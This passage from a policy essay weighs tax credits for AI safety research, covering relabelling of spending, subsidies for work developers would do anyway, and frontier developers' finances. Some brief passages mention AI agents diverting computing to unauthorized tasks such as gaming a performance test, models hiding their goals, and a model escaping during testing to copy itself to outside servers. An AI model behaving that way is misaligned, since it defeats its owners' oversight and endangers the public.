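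Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, along with office salaries, travel and equipment. If companies had relabeled some of these other items as research, their other administrative expenses should drop at the threshold, and they did. Among large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about 26 percent of the research spending they needed to qualify. For a company with sales of 1 billion yuan, this would mean that about 8 million of the required 30 million yuan came from other administrative expenses.

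The drop appeared only at the threshold for a company's own size group, which makes a coincidence unlikely. Chen and colleagues also found no sign that companies were misreporting their sales. They modelled how companies choose between real research and relabelling, and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled. Some of the drop may have come from companies cutting office costs to pay for research or recording research they had previously overlooked. The program also produced real research, so the evidence does not show that tax incentives fail.

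Chinese manufacturers in 2011 were very different from US AI developers today, but the advocacy group's credit has a similar threshold, set at the developer's spending the year before. On Haykel's reading, a developer gains millions by spending the few extra dollars needed to pass it.

The UK tax authority, HMRC, first estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6 percent of the cost of its research tax reliefs in 2020–21. After it began investigating randomly chosen claims from small and medium-sized companies, it raised the estimate to 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. About half of the sampled claims broke the rules at least in part. HMRC found that no qualifying research had taken place in almost a third of the sample, as reported in NotLtd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*.

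The rate has since fallen. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts error and fraud at £475 million, or 5.3 percent of spending on the reliefs, compared with 9.9 percent in 2022–23. The latest figure relies partly on assumptions about recent changes to the reliefs, and HMRC cannot check those assumptions until it investigates a sample of claims.

HMRC had doubled the number of staff checking research claims and set up an anti-abuse unit, so enforcement probably helped, though it may also have deterred some honest companies. According to HMRC, claims from small and medium-sized companies fell from 71,905 for 2021–22 to 55,325 for 2022–23.

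The British figures are more reassuring for large companies, such as frontier developers. The estimated rate in 2025–26 was 4.4 percent in the schemes that large companies use and 11.0 percent in the schemes for smaller ones. But the British rules only require the work to be research, and much of a frontier developer's technical work would meet that test. Neither rate measures how often companies would misstate the purpose of real research.

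### What relabelling would earn under the advocacy group's credit

The table applies the 25 percent rate to Haykel's fictional developer, Matrix. It compares a credit on all spending, paid once the total exceeds last year's, with a credit on the increase alone.

| Reported last year | Reported this year | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $39 million | $40 million | $10 million | $0.25 million |
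| $39 million | $60 million, of which $20 million is existing work under a new label | $15 million | $5.25 million |
| $59 million, after adding the same existing work to last year's total | $60 million | $15 million | $0.25 million |
| $41 million | $40 million | $0 | $0 |
| $41 million | $42 million, of which $2 million is existing work under a new label | $10.5 million | $0.25 million |

Relabelling $20 million of existing work as safety research adds $5 million to either credit without producing any new research. A credit on the increase in spending pays much less for work that Matrix was already doing, but relabelling can still inflate it. In the second row, $5 million of the $5.25 million comes from relabelling.

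As the third row shows, Congress could remedy this by requiring Matrix to apply the same definition to both years. The relabelled work would then raise last year's total too, and the credit on the increase would fall back to $0.25 million. This requirement would not fix a credit on all spending, because $60 million still exceeds $59 million.

In the last two rows, safety spending has fallen from $41 million to $40 million, so Matrix is due nothing. By relabelling $2 million of other work as safety research, it can collect $10.5 million if the subsidy covers all safety spending, but only $0.25 million if it covers just the increase. Companies in this position have the strongest reason to relabel, as companies just below the Chinese thresholds did.

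With a credit for increases in spending, Matrix could cut its spending one year and restore it the next to earn the credit again. Section 41 reduces this problem by measuring increases against a three-year average.

All these figures assume a true tax credit. If the $10 million were only exempt from the 21 percent tax, as in Haykel's example, it would save Matrix $2.1 million, and relabelling $20 million would save a further $1.05 million. The incentive would then be worth 5.25 cents per dollar of safety research, less than the 14 cents that section 41 initially pays. A company that had to choose would often do better to claim its safety work under section 41, so lawmakers would need to settle whether the incentive is a credit or an exemption before it could have much effect.

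### Arbel's reply

Arbel says the most serious objection to safety subsidies is that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability work. Arbel answers that AI companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy to capability work, especially given the risk to their reputations.

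This argument is persuasive about diversion, since a developer that spends billions on capability research has little reason to set up a sham safety project for another $5 million. But relabelling only requires someone in the finance department to enter $20 million of existing experiments under another heading. The engineers carry on as before, and the subsidy can go to shareholders, chips or anything else. The Chinese companies that relabelled office costs didn't have to change their research.

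The risk to reputation deters clear fraud better than it deters generous interpretation. A developer caught claiming the subsidy for an office party would be embarrassed, but one that claimed its entire $30 million feedback round could defend the claim publicly, and its own staff may sincerely believe the defense. Ren and colleagues observe that people often assume work from safety teams and well-known safety researchers is relevant to safety.

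Arbel also expects the credit to influence where a research director assigns the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. If $5 million is enough to change that decision, it is also enough to justify paying an accountant to classify more of the company's spending as safety research.

### Audits, attestation and publication

Arbel says the companion article with Eyal-Cohen proposes audits and attestation to address this problem. An earlier version, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), suggests that the IRS draw on its experience with research claims, require detailed safety documentation and use industry benchmarks as they emerge.

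The IRS has experience checking whether costs are real and whether employees did research, but judging the purpose of an AI experiment would be new to it. According to Narotzki, the professors acknowledge that tax authorities may lack the expertise and might need extensive retraining or outside help. Benchmarks would not make up for this lack of expertise, because so many of them track general capability.

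Documentation is most useful if the company writes it before it knows how the project will turn out. If developers had to register projects with CAISI, each entry could also name the other teams that expect to use the results. An auditor could then check the entry against computing logs and later product releases. A description written at tax time is much weaker evidence, and an AI company can use its own models to produce one with little effort.

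HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* describes a UK government consultation on approving claims for research tax relief in advance. Advance approval would suit AI safety well, because a developer could ask about a project that mixes safety with other work before spending money on it, and the answers would gradually clarify what counts as safety research.

Attestation means that someone vouches for the claim, and its value depends on who that person is and who pays them. NotLtd reports that HMRC found slightly more non-compliance in claims prepared with a specialist research tax agent than in other claims. This suggests that a paid expert's involvement is a poor guarantee of a valid claim, though it doesn't prove that agents make claims worse, because companies with doubtful claims may be more likely to hire one. A safety researcher chosen by the government and liable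 for false statements would be more credible than a consultant chosen by the developer.

The advocacy group would also make developers publish their findings. Haykel calls this a straightforward way for outsiders to assess whether the credit promotes meaningful research. Publication is the best of the proposed checks because AI researchers outside the company can recognize capability research presented as safety work more easily than an IRS examiner can. It also lets others benefit from the work.

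A paper does not normally show what the research cost. A developer could publish the results of a $200,000 experiment and assign $20 million of computing to it. Redactions would also hide some of the most sensitive work, such as studies of how a model could help build a weapon. The agencies would still have to decide what counts as an adequate publication. They could require each paper to identify the subsidy claim it supports and report the staff time and computing used, so that outside researchers could notice when the cost was implausibly high for a modest result.

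The small number of frontier developers makes it more practical to check which spending counts as safety research. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary credit does more for real research when companies have little incentive to relabel other spending, but a credit with a threshold can do better when relabelling is common. The threshold draws fewer companies into the program, so the government can examine each one more closely. A safety credit would have few claimants even without a threshold. The IRS could audit each of them every year, with help from government AI specialists, and still pay only for increases in spending.

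Thorough audits would catch claims for office salaries and product work unrelated to safety. But an auditor and a developer could agree on every fact about the $30 million feedback round and still disagree about how much of it to count as safety research.

The evidence on relabelling favors starting with a narrow list and widening it, rather than starting with the broad categories that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel suggest. The list might include tests for dangerous capabilities, research on detecting deception, and giving outside researchers access to models. Ren and colleagues point out that some safety problems fade as models improve while others get worse, so officials would have to revise the list often. A narrow list would leave out some valuable work, including much training from human feedback. Congress could support that work through grants, because a grantmaker can read the proposal and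 decide how much of the project the public should pay for.

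## Safety work that improves the developer's own product

Even if developers labelled all their spending honestly, a safety credit could pay for research they would have done anyway. This problem, called low additionality, can affect any research subsidy, but it is a particular concern here because a lot of safety research also makes a model easier to sell.

### Which projects a credit changes

Let c be the cost of a project and b its private return, meaning what the developer expects to earn from it before subtracting the cost. A developer that cares only about profit goes ahead unaided if b ≥ c. A credit at rate t lowers its cost to (1 − t)c, so it then goes ahead if

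b ≥ (1 − t)c

The credit changes the decision only when b is at least (1 − t)c but less than c. Neither condition depends on benefits to other people.

The table applies a 25 percent credit to three imaginary projects that cost $100 million each.

| Project | Return to the developer | Goes ahead unaided? | Goes ahead with the credit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing a chatbot's false answers | $120 million | Yes | Yes |
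| Making an AI agent harder to hijack | $80 million | No | Yes |
| Detecting a model that hides its goals | $10 million, plus $1 billion of benefit to others | No | No |

The credit lowers the developer's cost to $75 million, which is enough to make the hijacking project happen. The government also pays $25 million toward reducing false answers and gets nothing for it. The detection project is by far the most valuable to society, but the developer still doesn't do it.

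Overall, the government pays $50 million and gets $100 million of new research, which is a good deal. But if the developer had five projects as profitable as the chatbot one, the government would pay $150 million for the same $100 million of research, and would do better to buy the research outright.

The detection project would need a credit rate of at least 1 − b/c, or 90 percent, to go ahead. The subsidy would be worthwhile, since the government would pay $90 million for $1 billion of benefit. Some research is even harder to subsidize because it lowers profits, for instance by giving the developer a reason to delay a release. If the detection project had a private return of minus $50 million, even a credit for its entire cost would not be enough.

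The test should also allow for Arbel's point that a credit affects how a company allocates resources. A developer with a limited number of engineers may turn down a profitable project because another is more profitable. Suppose the same team could make a net profit of $40 million on capability research. A safety project would then need a return of $140 million without the credit and $115 million with it. The developer would now take on the chatbot project because of the credit, so the money would no longer be wasted. But the detection project would need a larger subsidy than before, $130 million, which is more than the project costs.

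### What customers already pay for

OpenAI discovered early on that safety research could improve its product. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used feedback from 40 contractors to train new versions of the language model GPT-3, called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

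This training also took less than 2 percent of the computing power and data used in the model's original training, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The company made the InstructGPT models the default for customers building on its technology, and by then it needed no tax credit to continue this work.

A credit might have made a difference earlier. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI had worked on alignment for several years before applying any of that work to a product. The test uses the private return a developer expects when it decides whether to do the research, and in 2017 few people could have predicted the commercial value of this research.

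InstructGPT was a commercial success, but its safety gains were uneven. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of bias. OpenAI warned that following instructions better may make a model easier to misuse, and described reliable refusal as an open research problem. So the training made the model more useful to customers but may have increased the danger to everyone else from misuse.

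More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's sales to businesses. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed the software company to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Anthropic's model more secure than competitors'. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers by then. According to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky.

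Some of this is Anthropic's own account, and customers had other reasons to choose its models. The design company Figma picked one for a product because it wrote good code. Kahn found that most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks, but that this could change as the gap between models narrows. There is strong evidence that customers pay for reliability, reasonably good evidence that they pay for security, and much less evidence that they pay to protect strangers. A bank benefits directly when a model doesn't leak the bank's secrets, but it gains little beyond a good reputation when the model refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

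Safety has not always sold well. Arbel recounts that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage. Henry Ford II reportedly complained about the executive behind the campaign, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." AI developers may have a stronger incentive to make their products safe, because a misbehaving agent can do expensive damage to the business that uses it. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists possible consequences for the developer, including legal liability, higher security costs, slower deployment and loss of customers' trust.

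### How a developer recovers safety spending through its fees

Tsoy's model shows how a developer can profit from safety even if accidents never damage its own reputation. In the model, competing travel agencies might build chatbots on one developer's language model. Safer chatbots save the agencies money, so they will pay more for access, but the developer gets only part of the saving because it has to bargain with them over the fee.

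With a subscription fee, let φ be the provider's share of the saving, m the number of agencies and g the gain to each from some extra safety training. If the agencies add no safety training of their own, the provider pays for the extra training when

φmg ≥ c

The training would be worth its cost to the agencies and the provider together whenever the number of agencies times the gain to each is at least that cost (mg ≥ c). Suppose the training costs $30 million, five agencies would each gain $10 million, and the provider could collect half of those gains. The total gain would be $50 million, but the provider would collect only $25 million and would not pay for the training. A 25 percent credit would lower the provider's cost to $22.5 million, and the training would go ahead. If seven agencies each gained $10 million, the provider would collect $35 million and wouldn't need the credit.

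Tsoy found that providers invest more in safety when they charge a subscription than when they charge for each unit of text. A per-unit charge raises an agency's cost of serving each customer and makes the agency less competitive, so each dollar the provider collects costs the agency more than a dollar. Competition between providers would lower fees but leave safety investment about the same if agencies found it hard to switch providers.

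A credit for the provider may still fail to make the chatbots safer, because the agencies can do safety training of their own. Let P be the provider's contribution to safety training and K the level that agencies would pay to reach if the provider did nothing. The total is

N = max(P, K)

If P is below K, the agencies make up the difference, so when the provider does a little more, the agencies do less and N stays the same. A credit for the provider would save the agencies money without making their chatbots safer, unless it was large enough to raise P above K. A credit for the agencies would work better, because it would raise K. If doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, for example, cutting the agencies' training costs by 25 percent would raise K by about 15 percent.

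If P is already above K, the agencies do no safety training, and a credit for the provider raises the total. Both AI proposals would pay the research credit to developers. In this model, that is right only when customers rely on the developer's safety training and add little of their own.

None of this applies to catastrophes, which Tsoy excludes. The access fee reflects only the costs that agencies expect to bear. If someone used the language model to help start an epidemic, a travel agency would bear a tiny fraction of the harm, so it would pay almost nothing extra for a model that refused to help. Tsoy also assumes that training reduces accidents steadily as data accumulates, which is reasonable for common errors but not for a failure that nobody has yet seen. A subsidy that is the right size for preventing bad legal advice could therefore be far too small for preventing an epidemic.

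### Harm that customers do not bear

A different model, in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), does include a disaster that affects the whole economy. In it, firms' AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorized task, such as gaming a performance test. This reduces the owner's profits, and market prices partly restrain it. But as agents across the economy divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. Each firm treats that chance as beyond its control. If a precaution at one of 1,000 equal firms reduced the expected common loss by $10 million, that firm would save only $10,000.

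Firms in the model can pay to verify what their agents do. Pinter found that a small, coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off. More verification without a cut in capacity may not help. As agents do more useful work, wages rise, which makes that work less profitable and gives the agents more reason to divert capacity. A tax credit doesn't require anyone to cut capacity, so the model gives it only limited support. The model's firms are also users of AI, whereas the proposed credits would go to developers.

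*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also argues that developers have more reason to prevent accidents that harm their customers than accidents that harm outsiders. They have good reason to reduce false answers, because unreliability keeps customers from using AI for important work, and the company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. At the other extreme, a model could escape during testing, copy itself to outside servers and commit major cybercrimes. Preventing this brings no reliable competitive advantage, because the event is rare and its probability is very uncertain. Startups under pressure to increase revenue quickly have even less reason to spend money on prevention.

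Trout supports this with a survey of machine learning researchers, in which 70 percent said the field should give safety research higher priority. When the question also listed biased AI decisions as a safety problem, about as many respondents wanted higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that research on catastrophic risks is especially neglected. The survey is suggestive, but it measures researchers' opinions, not company spending.

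A developer has some private reason to prevent a catastrophe. The accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole US nuclear industry, and an AI disaster could do the same to AI companies. But a developer that took fewer precautions would save money at once, while its competitors would share the damage any accident did to the industry's reputation.

Safety work can also bring a developer low private returns when it prevents harms short of catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, and they may never have been customers of the company that made the system. Companies also have weak incentives to prevent harm that is delayed, spread thinly over many people or hard to trace to its source. A credit aimed only at catastrophes would not cover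 work to prevent these harms.

### Research that helps rivals

A developer pays for a safety discovery once, however many customers it has. Competition divides the customers between companies but doesn't reduce the cost of the discovery. Suppose a safety method costs $100 million to develop and would be worth $150 million to a company that served the whole market. If three companies split the market equally, each would gain $50 million from the method. None would develop it alone, even with a 25 percent credit, because it would still cost $75 million. If rivals can copy the method, each company also has a reason to wait for another to pay.

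Trout expects these problems to be worst for exploratory research. Improvements to training from human feedback can go into the next product, but some researchers think that safe AI will require entirely new designs, perhaps with mathematical guarantees. Developing them needs a large investment before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and would probably produce an idea that other companies could use.

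Trout proposes making developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own jointly. The insurer could fund safety research and spread the cost over all its members. In the example above, each of the three companies would pay about $33 million for a method worth $50 million to it. The proposal fits the problem better than a tax credit does, but Trout acknowledges that insurers would not fund speculative new designs unrelated to their members' existing products, and considers public grants essential for exploratory research. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the paper.

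A tax credit can still help with spillovers if developers must publish their findings to claim it, as the advocacy group proposes. Suppose a $100 million project earns its developer $120 million if the developer keeps the results secret and $100 million if it publishes them. Without a credit, the developer makes $20 million by keeping the results secret. With a 25 percent credit, it makes $25 million by publishing. The research would have happened anyway, but the government's $25 million makes the findings available to everyone.

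A credit for publishing safety results works only when it is worth more than the developer loses by publishing. If publishing reduced the developer's earnings from $120 million to $60 million, it would do better to keep the results secret and give up any credit worth less than $60 million. The findings most useful to competitors are often the most costly to share, so a flat credit is least likely to get those published.

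### Why the orphan drug credit wastes less

Drug credits also pay for some projects that would have gone ahead anyway, though Arbel does not estimate how many. It is therefore unreasonable to expect an AI safety credit to fund only work that needed the subsidy.

The orphan drug tax credit roughly selects projects with low private returns, because a drug for a disease with few patients usually has few sales. The label "safety research" does not separate profitable projects from unprofitable ones. Reducing false answers and detecting hidden goals could both qualify, although their private returns are very different.

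A drug company also has a better chance of being paid for the benefit it creates. If a drug works well for patients with a rare disease, their insurers may pay a high price for it. Seven years of exclusivity raise the company's return further. Suppose a drug costs $100 million to develop and would earn $60 million without exclusivity and $80 million with it. A 25 percent credit would cut the cost to $75 million, making the project profitable only with exclusivity. AI safety has no good equivalent of exclusivity, since safety techniques need to spread.

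### When a small subsidy is enough

A supporter of the credit might answer that a partial private return is an advantage, because the government covers only the gap. This is true of nearly profitable projects. If a $100 million project would earn $95 million, a 5 percent credit is enough to bring it about. The credit costs the government $5 million, and any public benefit beyond that is a gain.

The government doesn't know each project's private return. The developer knows more, but has a reason to understate the return. If every project gets the same subsidy rate, a low rate is enough only for projects that are already almost profitable, while a high rate pays more for projects that needed no help. A credit on the increase in spending would not solve this, because a developer whose sales are growing will probably expand its commercially useful safety work anyway.

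Congress could limit the list of qualifying research to work that brings developers little private return. It could leave out work that mainly improves a product's accuracy or protects paying customers, and set a higher rate for research on severe but unlikely failures and for methods that developers share with competitors. A higher rate would also increase the reward for relabelling, so the list would have to be short. At the 90 percent rate needed for the detection project, the government would pay nearly the whole cost, so it would have good reason to choose the projects itself and fund them through grants.

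## Subsidizing a few wealthy companies

A research subsidy can fund a project that a company wants to do but cannot pay for, or it can make one kind of research cheaper for a company that could already afford it. Small firms often need the money. Frontier developers can raise billions of dollars from investors, so a safety credit would have to influence them mainly by making safety research cheaper.

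### Which companies respond to subsidies

Some of the best evidence on smaller companies comes from a change in British tax law. The UK gave small and medium-sized companies more generous research tax relief than large ones, and in August 2008 it raised the asset limit for the more generous relief from €43 million to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022) compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it, based on their assets in 2007, before most had a reason to adjust their size to the rule.

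Companies below the limit then spent about £63,000 a year more on research than those above it, compared with an average of about £74,000 before the change. They also filed about 0.05 more patents a year, compared with an earlier average of 0.066. The patents are important evidence that the companies did more research, because relabelling office costs as research would not produce inventions.

Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage change in research when its cost rises by 1 percent. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about −4, so a 1 percent fall in cost raised research by about 4 percent. Earlier studies, mostly of larger companies, typically found values between −1 and −2. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think the companies in their sample responded more strongly because many were short of money. In support of this, they found a clear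 effect only in industries where companies hold little cash relative to their capital. They warn against applying their result to large companies.

Sabrina Howell found a similar pattern in US Department of Energy grants to small energy firms. Officials rank each competition's applicants before they know how many will win, so firms just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, compared them using rankings from 1995 to 2013. A first grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's patents, weighted by later patents' citations, by about 250 percent. In an earlier version of the research, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) found that a grant raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent.

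The effect on patents was larger for young firms and shrank by about 20 percent for each grant a firm had won before. Winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, which had a much smaller effect on patents per dollar and no detectable effect on employment or revenue. The estimate for the second grant is less reliable because too few firms applied to allow a comparison around a cutoff. Almost 40 percent of first-round winners never applied for the second grant, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*.

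The most discouraging result for an AI credit comes from British regional aid, which subsidized investment by manufacturers in poorer areas. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) estimated the aid's effects using changes in the European rules on which areas could receive it. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10 percent, but the whole effect came from small firms. Large companies took the money "without increasing activity". An earlier version of the study counted any firm with more than 150 employees as large.

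That program subsidized investment and jobs, though, and a company may respond differently to a research subsidy. Studies of larger companies' research are more relevant, and they found elasticities of −1 to −2. This suggests that a rich developer would respond to a safety credit, but much less than a small firm would.

### Small biotechnology firms and large drug companies

Drug incentives go both to large companies, which can pay for a rare-disease trial out of their sales, and to small biotechnology firms, which may have nothing on the market and depend on investors to fund their next trial.

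A priority review voucher suits a small firm well because the firm can sell it to a larger company. The orphan drug credit is less useful to a firm that owes no tax yet. US companies can generally carry unused business credits forward for up to 20 years, but waiting reduces a credit's value. If a firm has to wait five years to use a $10 million credit and its investors expect a 10 percent annual return, the credit is worth about $6.2 million today.

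The orphan credit therefore helps already profitable companies soonest. This fits Arbel's view that the credit mattered because it changed how rich companies used their money, but it doesn't prove that view. Small firms could also use the prospect of later tax savings, along with exclusivity and vouchers, to attract investors, and Arbel does not separate the responses of large and small companies.

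### The developers' finances in late 2026

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the cost of renting computing power at short notice. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

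At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's first filing that Anthropic had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised.

However, Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The company can easily cover the first year, but it will need much more revenue or investment to cover the rest. If its growth is disappointing, research that doesn't bring in revenue could be among the first things it cuts.

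OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the same quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but it was still spending about twice its revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) reports the loss for that quarter, and Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) gives $10.1 billion for the quarter before. Google, by contrast, can pay for AI out of its advertising business. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported a profit of about $35 billion on revenue of about $102 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

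Alphabet could use a $10 million tax credit as soon as it filed its return, but OpenAI probably owes little or no income tax, so it would have to wait until it made a profit. An ordinary credit would therefore do least for developers that are losing money, whose managers may be under the most pressure to favor products over safety research.

Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or transferable for developers that make a loss, and either would fix this. With a refundable credit, the Treasury would send OpenAI $10 million. With a transferable one, OpenAI would sell the credit to a profitable company for a little less than its face value. If the buyer paid $9.3 million, it would keep the other $700,000 of the subsidy despite having done no safety research. A refund is simpler and wastes less. The British relief in Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' study also offered cash to loss-making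 companies, but only to the smaller ones.

### Arbel's allocation argument

Arbel accepts that AI developers have plenty of money, but replies that the large drug companies did too. Arbel argues that the orphan credit worked because it solved "an allocation problem" rather than a financing problem, by changing where companies spent their next dollar. A safety credit would do the same inside an AI developer. Even if it were tiny compared with the developer's total budget, it could change a manager's choice between projects. Arbel thinks it could make a particular difference because safety teams start from such a low level. The government could also raise the rate if AI kept advancing quickly, or cut it if progress stalled.

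The argument is sound in principle. A company with unlimited cash still compares costs and returns, so a lower price can change its choice. How much it changes depends on the elasticity. If a developer spends a share S₀ of its research budget on safety and the government offers a credit at rate t, the new level is

S₁ = S₀ × (1 − t)^ε

Here ε is the elasticity. If a developer spends 5 percent of its budget on safety and the elasticity is −1, a 25 percent credit raises its safety spending by a third, to 5 × 0.75⁻¹, or about 6.7 percent of the original budget. The table shows how the result changes with the elasticity, assuming that the credit covers all safety spending and the developer labels that spending honestly.

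| Elasticity | Safety spending with the credit, as a share of the original budget | Cost of the credit, as a share of the original budget | New research per dollar of credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.25% | $0 |
| −0.5 | 5.8% | 1.4% | $0.54 |
| −1 | 6.7% | 1.7% | $1.00 |
| −2 | 8.9% | 2.2% | $1.75 |
| −4, as among smaller UK companies | 15.8% | 4.0% | $2.73 |

With an elasticity of −1, a developer with a $10 billion research budget would raise its safety spending from $500 million to $667 million. The Treasury would pay $167 million, the full cost of the new research, and the developer's own contribution would stay at $500 million. This is a respectable result for a subsidy, but the developer would still spend about 14 times as much on other research as on safety, compared with 19 times before.

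The 5 percent is only an assumption, because no frontier developer appears to publish what it spends on safety. Public companies must report their total research costs but don't have to separate out safety. The available estimate, from Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, is that developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in AI's power than in its safety. A ratio of 20 to 1 would put safety at just under 5 percent of the combined total, and a ratio of 200 to 1 at about 0.5 percent. Congress could get better data by requiring every company that claims the credit to publish its safety spending and total research spending.

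Low spending on safety also weakens Arbel's case for a credit. If safety receives 0.5 percent of the budget, a 25 percent credit with an elasticity of −1 raises its share to 0.67 percent. The smaller the safety team, the less a percentage credit adds. Congress could instead provide a fixed sum as a grant, which would do more for a small team.

### OpenAI's broken pledge

Arbel's main evidence that AI developers have an allocation problem is that OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power and delivered only 1 to 2 percent. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" (quoted in Haykel).

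The two percentages may not be directly comparable. OpenAI's announcement spread the 20 percent over four years, and the team lasted less than one, so at an even pace the team would have received no more than 5 percent. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had at the time. If that had since quadrupled, the promised 20 percent would have been 5 percent of the new total. Arbel does not say which total the 1 to 2 percent refers to. The team still seems to have received much less than OpenAI had led people to expect, and Leike's complaint supports that.

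This is good evidence of an allocation problem, since OpenAI had the computing power and used it for something else. It is weaker evidence that a modest credit would solve the problem. OpenAI had made its promise in public, and breaking it damaged the company's reputation and contributed to the loss of senior researchers, but this wasn't enough to change the decision. If the team did receive 2 percent and the elasticity was −1, the government would have needed a 90 percent credit to raise the team's share to 20 percent. Even if the fair target is 5 percent, the credit would have had to be 60 percent.

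A binding agreement would have addressed this case more directly. OpenAI had already named a figure, so a government could have offered to pay part of the cost on condition that the team received the computing power, and could have verified this from the data center's logs.

### When chips and researchers are scarce

A developer with money may still be unable to get enough chips. According to Anthropic's filing, computing power under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, and the company is evidently willing to pay a high price for more. A safety credit would not create chips, so at first a developer could expand its safety research only by taking chips from other work or outbidding other companies.

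Scarcity also lowers the credit's effective rate. Suppose a developer reserved a block of chips years ago for $60 million and now uses it for safety research. A 25 percent credit on that price comes to $15 million. But the block is now worth $100 million to the developer, because renting the same chips at short notice would cost that much. The credit therefore cuts the real cost of the research by 15 percent. With an elasticity of −1, safety research would grow by about 18 percent instead of 33 percent.

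If few people can do advanced safety work, subsidized developers may bid up their salaries. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues mention this risk, especially in the short run, although the rise in patents suggests that the British relief did more than increase pay. If a safety credit raised spending by a third but the price of safety research rose by 10 percent, developers would buy only about 21 percent more research.

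A developer can also staff safety work by moving its own capability researchers to it. Many of the skills are the same, and this is the kind of reallocation Arbel wants. If the developer instead hired from universities or government institutes, the credit would partly pay to relocate existing safety research, which might then become less open.

### What a small number of recipients changes

The British and American researchers could estimate the effect of a subsidy because they had many similar companies to compare. Howell's data covered more than 4,500 applicants. Only a few companies train frontier models, and all of them would presumably qualify for a safety credit, so there would be no similar companies without the credit to compare them with.

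The government would learn very little even from an experiment. If Congress chose three of six developers at random to receive the credit, the clearest possible result in the credit's favor would be that all three increased their safety spending by more than any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20 even if the credit had no effect. A real experiment would be harder to interpret, because the companies hire one another's staff and respond to one another's products.

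Officials could compare each developer's spending before and after the credit began, but safety budgets may grow for other reasons, such as a serious accident or a new law. So Congress would lack a good estimate of what the credit had achieved when deciding whether to renew it. British ministers had a much better basis for judging their research relief.

On the other hand, a government doesn't need to set one rate for everyone when it can talk to each company. Six of the largest AI companies and chipmakers signed the White House Accord. An official could examine a developer's accounts, agree on a baseline for its safety spending and offer to pay half the cost of specified research above that level. The government would then spend less on research the developer was going to do anyway. Making such agreements with thousands of small biotechnology firms would be impossible, which is a good reason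 for drug policy to use a single-rate tax credit.

Bargaining has its own risks. The developer knows far more than the official about its plans, and could threaten to cut its safety work to get better terms. Each company could also press for a definition of safety research that suited its existing projects. A government worried about this can regulate instead of offering a subsidy. Because there are so few developers, it could require specific tests or a minimum amount of safety computing and send inspectors to check.

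### Grants to researchers outside the companies

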